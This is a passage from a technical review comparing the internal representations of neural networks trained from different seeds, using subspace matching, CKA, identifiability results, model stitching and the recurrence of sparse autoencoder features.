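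However, removing one neuron can lead to the removal of others. Suppose network A has one neuron for brightness, one for cats and one for dogs. Network B has one for brightness, one that responds equally to cats and dogs, and one for horses. Assume that the four properties are uncorrelated and that all responses have mean zero and equal length. At ε = 0.5, A's cat neuron is removed first, because the nearest point in the span of B's neurons is 0.71 of its length away. A's dog neuron is removed for the same reason. B's cat-and-dog neuron could originally be reconstructed exactly from these two neurons, so it is removed once they are gone. B's horse neuron is removed because it has no counterpart in A. Only the brightness neurons remain, which gives a similarity of one third, even though B still represents part of the information in A about cats and dogs. Two networks can therefore share a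 good deal of information and still have a low score.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to VGG and ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training five networks with different seeds for each experiment. In most convolutional layers the maximum match was very small, and in the deeper networks it was almost empty. The scores varied little between pairs of networks.

Layers near the input and the output agreed better. Wang and colleagues give mundane explanations for both. Early filters have few parameters and receive the same images, so their responses lie in a low-dimensional space where agreement is easy. Near the output, two accurate classifiers must produce similar results, so the layer just before a linear output must also be similar. Consistent with this, they found no agreement near the output of their ImageNet VGG-16 networks, which were relatively inaccurate. Even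 where the maximum match was large, few of the simple matches were small, so the agreement did not come from single neurons or small groups.

Two untrained networks also showed some similarity, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the networks' initial weights, which come from the same random distribution. Brown and colleagues later found that untrained networks also matched under one-to-one matching, usually scoring higher than trained ones. A match between networks can therefore reflect their initialization as well as what they learn.

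Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned different representations or subspace match was the wrong measure. A year later, a different measure showed much greater similarity between networks.

### Comparing the geometry of a whole layer

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two layers arrange the same inputs. Let X be a table of activations with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each neuron, and let Y be the corresponding table for the other network. After subtracting its mean from every column, linear CKA is

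CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of M. An equivalent form makes the idea clearer. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, so that each entry of K or L is the dot product of two inputs' activations and measures how similar that layer makes them. The version in *RL's Razor* (2025) centres these tables with the matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones, and then computes

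CKA = ⟨HKH, HLH⟩ / (‖HKH‖ · ‖HLH‖)

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. This is the cosine similarity between two tables of similarities. If both networks place the same pairs of images close together and the same pairs far apart, the score is near 1, whatever the individual neurons do.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) compared CKA with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of neurons in each network that correlate most strongly. CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear change to either layer. Kornblith and colleagues proved that no measure with this property can give a meaningful answer when a layer has more dimensions than there are inputs. For example, three images give three points in the activation space of a four-neuron layer. If those points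 are in general position, an invertible linear map can take them to any other three such points, so the measure would score any two such layers as identical.

CKA avoids this problem because it stays the same only under rotation (including reflection) and overall scaling, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA reliably identifies corresponding representations in networks trained from different seeds, while CCA does not. This is good evidence that the networks' representations share some of their geometry. The corresponding layers may still not be nearly identical, since they can score higher than other pairs without scoring close to 1.

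Shared architecture may also explain part of the agreement. *Universality and individuality* used CKA to compare recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and found that the networks grouped by architecture in each of three small tasks.

### How one pair of layers can score both high and low

The contrast between near-empty matches and reliable correspondence under CKA looks like a contradiction, but a small example removes most of it. Network A has two neurons, a₁ and a₂, and network B has two partners for them, b₁ and b₂:

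aᵢ = √0.8 · sᵢ + √0.2 · pᵢ

bᵢ = √0.8 · sᵢ + √0.2 · qᵢ

Both networks share the signals s₁ and s₂, while only A has the p's and only B has the q's. All six signals are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1. So 80 percent of each neuron's variance comes from a signal that its partner also carries.

The correlation between each pair is 0.8. For CKA, after dividing by the number of inputs, XᵀX and YᵀY are both the identity matrix, and YᵀX is 0.8 times the identity:

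CKA = (0.8² + 0.8²) / (√2 · √2) = 0.64

For the subspace match, the nearest point to a₁ in B's span is 0.8b₁, which leaves a remainder of relative length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. The same holds for all four neurons, so at ε = 0.5 the pruning algorithm removes all of them and the maximum match is empty. At ε = 0.6 it removes none, and the match is complete.

The same calculation for other correlations shows how demanding the match is.

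| Correlation of each pair | Linear CKA | Smallest ε with a complete match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

Two layers whose neurons all correlate at 0.9 with their partners would seem very similar by most standards, yet they have no match at ε = 0.4. CKA counts partial agreement, whereas subspaces match only if they agree within the tolerance. Near-zero matches therefore rule out close agreement between the subspaces, but are compatible with a lot of rough agreement.

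In the conv1 results of Li and colleagues, the map without a penalty left about a third of the variance unexplained. That is a relative distance of about 0.58 on the same scale, so a typical conv1 unit would fail at ε = 0.5 and pass at ε = 0.6. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks, but what Li and colleagues described as a shared subspace could easily count as no match under the stricter definition.

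### What CKA can miss

In the example, every direction has the same variance. In real layers, activations vary much more along some directions than others, and CKA gives the high-variance directions far more weight. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) points out that linear CKA depends on the singular values of both representations, which measure how much the activations vary along each main direction.

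An extreme case shows how much this can matter. Take two layers with 100 neurons each, all uncorrelated within their own layer. One neuron has a variance of 100 and is identical in both networks. The other 99 have a variance of 1 and are unrelated between the networks. Then

CKA = 100² / (100² + 99) = 0.99

although 99 of the 100 neurons, with about half of the total variance, have nothing in common. The maximum match contains just 1 percent of the neurons at any tolerance below 1. A high CKA score can come from a few dominant directions, such as the overall brightness of an image.

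This is a serious gap for the natural abstraction hypothesis. A concept that occurs in one input out of a thousand usually adds little variance to a layer, so CKA would hardly change if one run learned it and another did not. Li and colleagues suspected that the features missing from some of their networks were the rare ones.

CKA can also be low when the layers contain the same information. Suppose that all 100 neurons are identical in both networks and have a variance of 1, and then multiply one neuron in the second network by 10. Each layer is still an exact linear function of the other, and the maximum match is complete even at ε = 0. CKA falls to

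CKA = (99 + 10²) / (√100 · √(99 + 10⁴)) = 0.20

Whether this counts as a real difference depends on the purpose of the comparison. The stretched neuron dominates the distances between inputs, but the next layer could undo the stretch by dividing its weights on that neuron by 10.

CKA is also symmetric, so it cannot show whether one network's representation predicts the other's better than the reverse. In the example with cats and dogs, network A's neurons predict B's cat-and-dog neuron perfectly, but B's neuron doesn't show which of A's two neurons, cat or dog, is active. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) reports an asymmetry of this kind between a linear network and a ReLU network trained on the same data, which was generated by a linear rule. The linear network made more accurate predictions at almost every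 sample size, yet knowing which inputs were close together in the ReLU network revealed more about the linear network's representation than the reverse.

### When equal predictions force a linear match

The layer before the output is a special case because agreement between models can be proved there. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that for a large family of models, the learned representation is identifiable up to a linear map, meaning that two models that fit the data perfectly can differ in this layer only by an invertible matrix.

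As Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, set it out, the result covers models whose predictions have the form

q(y | x) = exp(η(x) · t(y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the input and y is the answer. The vector η(x) is the network's penultimate layer, t(y) is the list of output weights for answer y, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ordinary classifiers and language models that predict the next token have this form.

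The core of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose a second network, with η′ and t′, gives the same probability to every answer for every input. Pick a reference answer y₀ and take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and y₀. The Z terms cancel, which leaves

η(x) · [t(y) − t(y₀)] = η′(x) · [t′(y) − t′(y₀)]

If the layer has D neurons, choose D answers whose differences from y₀ are linearly independent, and stack these differences as the rows of a matrix T for the first network and T′ for the second. Then Tη(x) = T′η′(x), and therefore

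η(x) = T⁻¹T′ η′(x)

The matrix T⁻¹T′ is the same for every input. This turns Wang and colleagues' informal explanation of agreement near the output into a theorem.

The theorem depends on conditions that real networks meet only partly. One is that the network must have enough possible outputs relative to the number of neurons in the layer. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens, more than enough for a layer of a thousand neurons. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten labels, which give only nine differences, so in a penultimate layer of 512 neurons, equal predictions fix at most nine directions and leave the rest undetermined. Nelson and colleagues mention an extension in which the agreement holds on a subspace of the layer.

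The proof also assumes infinite data and perfect optimization, so that the models' predictions are exactly equal. Nearly equal predictions may not be enough. Nelson and colleagues point to earlier work showing that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two language models, the usual measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, can be small even when their penultimate layers differ. This can happen with rare tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion, the divergence changes by only about 0.00001, but the logarithms of the probabilities, which the proof uses, differ by almost 14.

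In experiments with limited data, Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to a linear match as the models and datasets grew. But even a perfect match would leave the basis undetermined, because T⁻¹T′ can mix all the neurons. It would also be only modest evidence for natural abstractions, because two models with the same predictions must match linearly even if neither has any concept that a person would recognize.

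### How much error each kind of alignment leaves

For earlier layers, Nelson and colleagues prove a weaker result. Suppose two networks compute the same outputs, and suppose that in each of them the part after the layer in question roughly preserves distances. Then the map from one network's layer to the other's also roughly preserves distances, so it must be close to a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift). The remaining error is at most

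ε = c · √(2L + L²) · Δ

where Δ is the largest distance between any two inputs in the layer, L is the amount by which the later part may stretch or shrink small distances, and c depends on the number of dimensions.

This bound is very loose in practice. For three dimensions, c is about 18.8, so the bound exceeds Δ unless L is below roughly 0.0014, a distortion of about 0.14%. The proof also requires the later part to be smooth and to send different activations to different outputs, and a ReLU violates both conditions. A small test still supported the general prediction. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on handwritten digits, compressing each image to two numbers, and varied how much the decoder could distort distances. The paired representations agreed better after a rigid alignment when the decoder distorted distances less.

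The measurements on ordinary pre-trained networks are more useful. Nelson and colleagues took pairs of networks that differed in seed and aligned their penultimate layers in four ways. A permutation reorders the neurons and can flip their signs. A rigid alignment can rotate the layer and scale it by a single factor. A linear alignment can apply any matrix. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions in each network separately, choosing those along which the activations are as statistically independent as possible, then pairs the directions of the two networks. The table gives the average distance that remains between the two networks' representations of the same input, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two inputs.

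| Pair of networks | Permutation | ICA | Rigid | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language model) | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

A rotation achieves most of the improvement that an unrestricted linear map makes over a permutation. In ResNet-18, the rotation cuts the error by 46 percent and the linear map cuts it by 54 percent. In Pythia, the figures are 32 and 40 percent. The layer's geometry is therefore much more similar between the two networks being compared than its axes are, as Li and colleagues had claimed for small groups of neurons.

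A good deal of error remains even after the best linear map. Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the language models excellent, but an error of 0.131 is hard to judge without the corresponding figure for unrelated networks. The largest distance between any two inputs may also depend on a few outliers, which would make every error in that row look small. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows. Nelson and colleagues also fitted and scored the alignments on the same data, which favours the linear map because it has the most freedom to fit chance patterns in the sample.

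The ICA column gives some evidence on whether the data favour one basis. ICA chooses directions in each network without using information from the other, so it can help only if the networks share some preferred directions. It achieved 25 percent of the improvement from a rigid alignment for Pythia and 40 percent for ResNet-18, so some of the basis seems recoverable from each network's activations alone. These percentages don't show that the rest of the basis is arbitrary, because ICA may have missed shared directions that are not statistically independent.

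### Noise and the amount of data

Agreement between networks also depends on their training data. Umar and Laio trained pairs of identical networks on separate samples from the same source and varied both the noise and the sample size. To measure alignment, they took each input's nearest neighbour in one network and found where it ranked among that input's neighbours in the other. The score is zero when these ranks are random and rises as they concentrate among the closest ranks.

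For a linear network with one hidden layer, they derived the alignment exactly under some simplifying assumptions. The correct answer is a weighted sum of d input values plus random noise, and each network sees n examples. Write α = n/d for the amount of data, and let SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, be the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise. The correlation ρ between the two learned representations is then

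ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1

ρ = α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1

and the alignment score is −½ log(1 − ρ²) − ½ρ², which grows with ρ. For two levels of noise, the formula gives:

| Examples per input dimension (α) | ρ at SNR = 1 | ρ at SNR = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Reducing noise always makes the two networks' representations more similar, but adding data only sometimes does. At α = 1, each network has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly, including the noise. The noise then dominates the solution, and because it differs between the two networks, their representations have nothing in common. Beyond that point, more data averages the noise out.

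ReLU networks followed the same pattern in simulations, although their alignment dipped at this point without reaching zero. Umar and Laio also found the pattern in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, where they added noise by replacing some labels with random ones.

Better alignment did not always come with higher accuracy. In the linear and ReLU networks with plenty of data, groups trained at different signal-to-noise ratios had the same test error but different degrees of alignment. With very little data, the groups trained at the higher ratio were better aligned but less accurate.

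These experiments vary the training data, whereas most studies of seeds keep it fixed, and the CIFAR-10 pairs started from the same weights. The exact figures therefore don't carry over to two runs trained on the same noisy examples, because those runs could agree by fitting the same noise. The linear model also has only one correct set of weights, so it is bound to converge with enough data. Still, the result is a reason to interpret failures to converge cautiously, since two networks trained on small or noisy samples may disagree even when the data contain a single structure that both would learn with more examples.

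## Joining parts of two trained networks (model stitching)

Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and measures how well the combination performs. Unlike the measures so far, which only compare two layers, it takes into account how the rest of the network uses them. This matters because two runs may differ a lot in directions that later layers don't use, or only slightly in a direction that those layers depend on.

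### The procedure

Split two trained networks, f and g, at the same layer. The early part of f, written f₁, is the sender, and the late part of g, written g₂, is the receiver. A small connecting layer s, the connector, turns the sender's activations into input for the receiver, so the stitched network computes

h(x) = g₂(s(f₁(x)))

The experimenter freezes f and g and trains only s. The stitching penalty is the error that the join adds:

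penalty = error of h with the best connector − error of g

If g misclassifies 5 percent of test images and the stitched network h misclassifies 6 percent, the penalty is 1 percentage point. The penalty is negative if h does better than g.

The connector has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. In convolutional networks it is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map to the channels at every position of the image. In transformers it applies the same linear map to every token. Either kind can mix channels but can't move information from one position to another.

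Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015. According to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021), their stitched networks often came close to the accuracy of the originals, and at shallow layers this could happen even when the network supplying the early layers had learned a different task. Csiszárik and colleagues applied stitching to networks trained from different seeds, as Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) did independently in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*.

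### Results for networks with different seeds

Bansal and colleagues describe two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces internal representations that are incompatible with those of all other runs. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

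Bansal and colleagues trained two copies of each of six image classifiers: a ResNet-18, versions of it with half and double the width, a 164-layer ResNet, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. When they stitched the copies together on CIFAR-10, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at every layer. Pairs that had no training images in common gave similar results. They call two networks stitching-connected if every join between them has a low penalty, and they conjecture that ordinary training almost always produces such networks.

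A penalty of three percentage points is not always negligible, since it means 60 percent more mistakes for a classifier that gets 5 percent of images wrong. Still, the penalties would be much larger under the snowflakes scenario.

Csiszárik and colleagues got similar results with three convolutional designs. In ResNet-20, the stitched networks came close to the receiver's accuracy at most layers. The worst join, after the first convolutional layer, reached 80 percent of the receiver's accuracy. Stitched networks also performed better when the original networks were wider, although Brown and colleagues later found that one-to-one agreement between neurons did not increase with width. Wide networks tolerate more noise, which might explain why they are easier to stitch.

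When the connector was trained from random starting weights, it sometimes got stuck at a poor solution. Training worked consistently when Csiszárik and colleagues started from the linear map that best predicts the receiver's usual activations. This gives some support to the suspicion that Li and colleagues found high errors in deeper layers because their maps were poorly trained.

### How much the connector can do by itself

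A "simple" connector can still have many weights. The vision transformer of Bansal and colleagues has activation vectors with 768 entries, so its linear connector has 768², or about 590,000, weights. A good result might therefore come from the connector and receiver, with little contribution from the sender.

Bansal and colleagues tested this by using an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high at later layers, so the connector could not make up for the sender's lack of training there. At early layers the penalty was low even with the untrained sender, so a successful join at those layers is weak evidence that two runs have learned the same thing.

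They also enlarged the connector's window from 1×1 to as much as 9×9 positions, which hardly changed the error. But they tested only pairs of trained networks, where the error was already low, so we don't know whether a larger connector would also lower the error for an untrained sender, which is the more important question. Retraining the whole receiver is clearly too permissive a test, since Bansal and colleagues found that it can fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one.

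### Why use stitching instead of a similarity score

One argument for stitching is that it ignores activity that the task doesn't need. Suppose that a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons with variance 1, and that a second layer has exact copies of them plus 1,000 neurons containing only random noise of the same variance. Then

CKA = 100 / (√100 · √1,100) = 0.30

although the second layer has all the information in the first. A connector can simply discard the noise, so the penalty is zero.

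CKA can also miss an important change. Shuffling the positions in a convolutional layer's grid destroys the image's spatial layout, but CKA scores the shuffled layer as identical to the original because the shuffle is mathematically a kind of rotation. A 1×1 connector can't undo the shuffle, so the stitched network would do badly.

Bansal and colleagues add that the penalty has understandable units, whereas the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and one of 0.9 is hard to interpret. The penalty can also depend on which network supplies the early layers. When they joined early layers trained on 25,000 images to late layers trained on 10,000, the combined network performed better than the original 10,000-image network. They took this to mean that the early layers had learned a better version of the same representation.

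The two measures can disagree substantially. Bansal and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network trained with labels to one whose representation came from unlabelled images. CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty was at most 3 points. Csiszárik and colleagues produced such a disagreement deliberately. They stitched a network to itself with a connector that initially changed nothing, then trained the connector to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy stayed essentially the same.

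### What a successful stitch shows

A low penalty shows that a simple map can extract from the sender whatever the receiver needs for the task. It does not show that the neurons or features of the two networks correspond, because a linear connector can mix all the channels. It also doesn't show what the sender represents beyond what the receiver uses.

The connectors are some evidence against a neuron-by-neuron match. Like Li and colleagues, Csiszárik and colleagues used an L1 penalty to make the linear connector sparse. Connectors fitted to the receiver's activations lost accuracy drastically once 80 to 90 percent of their weights were zero. Connectors trained on the task lost less accuracy. Two networks can also have more than one good connector between them. At the first three layers of a small convolutional network, averaging two good connectors could give a bad one, so the two were different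 solutions.

Restricting the connector makes a successful stitch more informative:

| Connector | What a successful stitch requires |
|---|---|
| Identity (no change) | Corresponding neurons in the same positions |
| Permutation | Corresponding neurons in any order |
| Rotation | Similar geometry, with any choice of axes |
| Any linear map | The information the receiver needs, in linearly readable form |

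Identity stitching joins two networks without transforming the activations passed between them. It normally fails for independently trained networks, but Brown and colleagues found that it works better when the networks share frozen early blocks. Csiszárik and colleagues fitted rotations to the receiving network's activations. At later layers, these worked as well as unrestricted linear maps fitted in the same way, which suggests that the runs shared much of their geometry there.

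*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* does without a trained connector. It describes each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. Rotating or rescaling the whole layer does not change these similarities if they are measured by cosine. The method relies on the observation that angles between encodings stay the same from run to run. In general this can only be approximately true, because Nelson and colleagues found considerable error between two seeds even after the best rigid alignment.

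### Mismatched layers can also be stitched

If a low penalty means that two layers do the same job, stitching a layer to its counterpart in the other network should give a lower penalty than stitching it to a distant layer. Bansal and colleagues had joined only corresponding layers, so they could not check this. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched every residual block of each network to every block of the others.

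A sender layer could be joined successfully to nearly any receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, although the researchers had expected high accuracy only where the depths roughly matched. For instance, activations from near the end of one network worked as input to a layer near the beginning of another. Joining an early sender layer to a much later receiver layer gave lower accuracy. Untrained networks mostly gave low accuracy, so an overly powerful connector does not seem to explain the result.

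Hernandez and colleagues consider two explanations. Late layers may retain everything the receiver needs, especially if it needs only the class of the image. Alternatively, the connector may produce activations that lead to the right answer but are quite unlike those the receiver normally gets. They call this second explanation the hacking hypothesis.

To test the hypothesis that the original connectors were hacking the receiver, they trained a second set to imitate the receiver's normal activations. If the hypothesis was right, the original connectors' output should have been much further from those activations than the second set's output. It was usually further away, but not by as much or as consistently as they had predicted, and they did not consider the hypothesis confirmed.

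### Training the connector on the task or on the activations

The two sets of connectors represent two ways of stitching. Task-loss matching trains the connector to make the stitched network give correct answers. Direct matching trains it to reproduce the receiver's normal activations, without using the labels or the receiver's later layers:

task-loss matching: minimise the average of loss(g₂(s(f₁(x))), y)

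direct matching: minimise the average of ‖s(f₁(x)) − g₁(x)‖

Here y is the correct label and g₁ is the early part of g, which the stitched network leaves out.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared these methods on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer, they found the most similar layer in another network and counted how often it was the layer at the same position. They did the same within each network, where a layer should be most similar to itself. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. The last row gives the percentage expected from guessing among the ResNet's 8 blocks or the transformer's 12.

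| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Different seeds, ResNet | Different seeds, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

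Task-loss matching often ranked another layer as a better match for a given layer than that layer itself. This seemingly absurd result may be partly a ceiling effect, because tiny differences decide the ranking if many joins reach nearly full accuracy. The high accuracy of joins between distant layers is a more serious problem.

Across seeds, direct matching was much better at finding the right ResNet layer, though CKA was better still. For the transformers, both kinds of stitching scored close to chance when judged by accuracy, so they give little evidence that particular layers correspond. Even CKA was right only about a third of the time.

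Balogh and Jelasity also tested the hacking hypothesis more directly. For each receiver layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the layer's normal activations from unusual ones, then applied it to the connectors' output. After task-loss matching, the detector could usually separate the stitched activations from normal ones completely, even though the stitched networks classified images very well. It could do so for some corresponding layers too, and even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the connector started as the identity. With direct matching, high-accuracy joins had normal-looking activations.

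This is good evidence that task-loss matching can overstate similarity, but direct matching can understate it. Direct matching treats all errors of the same size alike, so a connector might reproduce nearly all of the variance in a layer and still miss a low-variance direction that the receiver depends on. Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct matching severely reduced accuracy at several layers where task-loss matching worked. When they restricted both kinds of connector to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, task-loss matching did better in each case, so the directions with the most variance were not the most useful ones.

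*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) calls task-loss matching overly "forgiving" and direct matching overly "penalizing". Its compromise is to train the connector so that the layers after the join, up to the penultimate one, behave as they do in the intact receiver. This penalizes errors only slightly if they have no effect on later layers, but it does penalize a connector that gets the right answer through unusual intermediate activations.

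### Networks that rely on different cues

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, asked whether stitching could detect that two networks use different information. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits, with a different colour for each digit, so a network could classify the images by shape, colour or both. They then used altered versions of the images to train one ResNet-18 to rely on shape and another to rely on colour.

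Joining the colour network to the shape network, and training the connector on the original coloured digits, produced a network that was more accurate than the shape network alone at all five depths tested. By the usual standard the two networks were fully compatible, although they had learned to use different properties of the image.

The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. Smith and colleagues ruled this out by using plain patches of colour without digits. They trained a sender on these patches and joined it to a network trained only on greyscale digits. The connector had to turn each colour into its assigned digit. The stitched network got 100 percent of the patches right, compared with 99 percent for the digit network on its own task.

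In one experiment, clusters of random noise, one for each class, replaced the sender. Joined to an ImageNet classifier, the noise gave 4.8 percent accuracy at the earliest join, 96.6 percent at the third and 100 percent at the last three. The intact classifier scored 76.1 percent on real photographs. In another experiment, a sender trained on photographs and a receiver trained on birdsong reached 88.4 percent when joined just before the final layer. The birdsong network scored 78.0 percent on its own task.

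Smith and colleagues think that these joins worked mainly because the sender's activations formed well-separated clusters. Some linear algebra shows why that is enough. Suppose that the ten classes have cluster centres m₁ to m₁₀, and that none of these is a weighted sum of the others. For any ten target vectors t₁ to t₁₀, there is then a matrix S with

S mₖ = tₖ for every class k

If each tₖ is an activation that the receiver assigns to class k, the stitched network classifies every centre correctly, whatever the clusters originally represented. It will usually classify points near the centres correctly too. A 1×1 connector is more restricted in early layers, because it has to apply the same map at every image position.

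The noise and birdsong experiments differ greatly from an ordinary comparison of seeds, because the connector learned a task the receiver had never been trained on. The coloured digits experiment is much closer to such a comparison. Two runs trained on the same photographs might likewise differ in whether they recognize dogs by ears or by fur. If nearly every dog photograph contains both cues, stitching could still give a penalty near zero. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since it may show only that both networks sort images into the classes people chose.

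*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that ordinary stitching fails here because it doesn't account for the networks' invariances, the changes to an input that leave a network's representation the same. Changing the digit but not the background should make little difference to a network that classifies by colour, but a large difference to one that classifies by shape. A test set in which colour and digit always agree can't show this difference.

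### The theory of stitching error

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, derive two results that help explain these experiments. One concerns a join just before a linear output layer. If the receiver is a matrix W with linearly independent rows, and the connector is a matrix S, the stitched network computes

h(x) = W S f₁(x)

One can choose S to make WS equal any matrix of the right size, so finding the best connector is the same as finding the best linear output layer for the sender. The stitched network's error equals the sender's error and does not depend on what the receiver learned. Two runs with equal accuracy have a penalty of about zero at this layer even if their features are unrelated.

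The other result covers joins at deeper points in the network. Let R be the receiver network's ordinary mean squared error, and let D be the mean squared distance that remains between the two layers' activations after the best direct match. Let κ be the largest factor by which the receiver can magnify the distance between two activations. With the best connector,

stitched error ≤ (√R + κ√D)²

For example, if R = 0.04, D = 0.01 and κ = 1, the stitched error is at most 0.09. But if κ = 10, the bound is 1.44, which is 36 times the receiver's own error and no longer useful. A deep network can greatly magnify some small differences, so the bound may often be loose.

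Insulla and colleagues express D in terms of kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, and conclude that well-aligned representations can be stitched. But a high CKA score does not guarantee a good stitch. In the earlier example, where one shared neuron gave two otherwise unrelated layers a CKA of 0.99, D is 99, about half of the total variance.

They also point out that stitchable representations need not be aligned, which is consistent with the unusual activations that Balogh and Jelasity detected.

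### Controls for comparing seeds

Researchers can attribute a low penalty to what two runs have learned only if they compare it with the penalty for an untrained sender at the same depth, using the same connector trained in the same way. The gap between the two penalties may be small at early layers because the untrained sender already does well there.

The receiver should also be stitched to itself, since a connector can improve accuracy without translating anything. Smith and colleagues saw this when they stitched their shape network to itself. They also found that, at some layers, stitching the shape and colour networks together raised accuracy in both directions. A negative penalty therefore doesn't by itself show that the sender's representation is better, because each network's representation would then have to be better than the other's. This casts doubt on the inference that Bansal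 and colleagues drew from their 25,000-image network, at least without a self-stitched baseline.

To show that corresponding layers fit especially well, an experiment also needs joins between layers at different depths. Running direct matching alongside task-loss matching helps show whether a good result depends on unusual activations. The most demanding control is a test set in which cues that normally occur together conflict, such as a digit on a background of the wrong colour. Building this test set requires some idea of which cues the networks might be using, which is easy for coloured digits and much harder for photographs.

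Balogh and Jelasity regard a failed join under task-loss matching as usable evidence that two layers are functionally different. But a join can also fail because the connector's training got stuck, so the experimenter should try several starting points, including the direct match, before drawing that conclusion.

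## How many sparse autoencoder features recur across seeds

Stitching and CKA compare whole layers, so neither can show whether models from two training runs share individual features. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to offer a way to list those features. If such a list is a fact about the model, a second SAE trained on the same model from different starting weights should produce the same list. Researchers test this by retraining only the SAE.

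### Matching two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 8 billion tokens.

Besides its decoder direction, each feature has an encoder direction that determines which activations switch it on. The two start out equal but can diverge during training, so Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They count a feature as shared if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

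By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. The matched pairs formed two groups, close counterparts and nearly unrelated pairs, which partly justifies a cut-off between them. The shared fraction was essentially the same when Paulo and Belrose let several features have the same partner.

The overlap between seeds depends on how the SAE is built and trained. In Pythia-160M, it fell as the dictionary size and the number of active features k increased, and rose with longer training. It was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. In GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty had more overlap between seeds than TopK SAEs.

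The effect of dictionary size is the hardest to reconcile with the hope of a complete list of features, because larger dictionaries were supposed to come closer to one. The 30 percent overlap between the 131,000-feature SAEs for Llama 8B fits this trend, but Llama is also a different and much larger model, so dictionary size may not fully explain the result.

Earlier studies reported that GPT-2 SAEs with different seeds shared more than 90 percent of their features. Paulo and Belrose point out that those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK. Both differences tend to increase overlap.

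### Features that only one run finds

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on the same Pythia layer, each with a different seed, for a total of nine. On average, about 35 percent of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

This figure is more informative than the overlap between two runs. If every feature had the same independent 42 percent chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1 percent (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. The actual share is far higher, so features must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share also fell slowly as the number of runs increased, and the curve that fitted it best levels off above zero.

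How often a feature is active partly explains whether it recurs. The most frequently active features tended to recur in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest in none. But many features that recurred in none were active more often than the typical feature that recurred in all eight.

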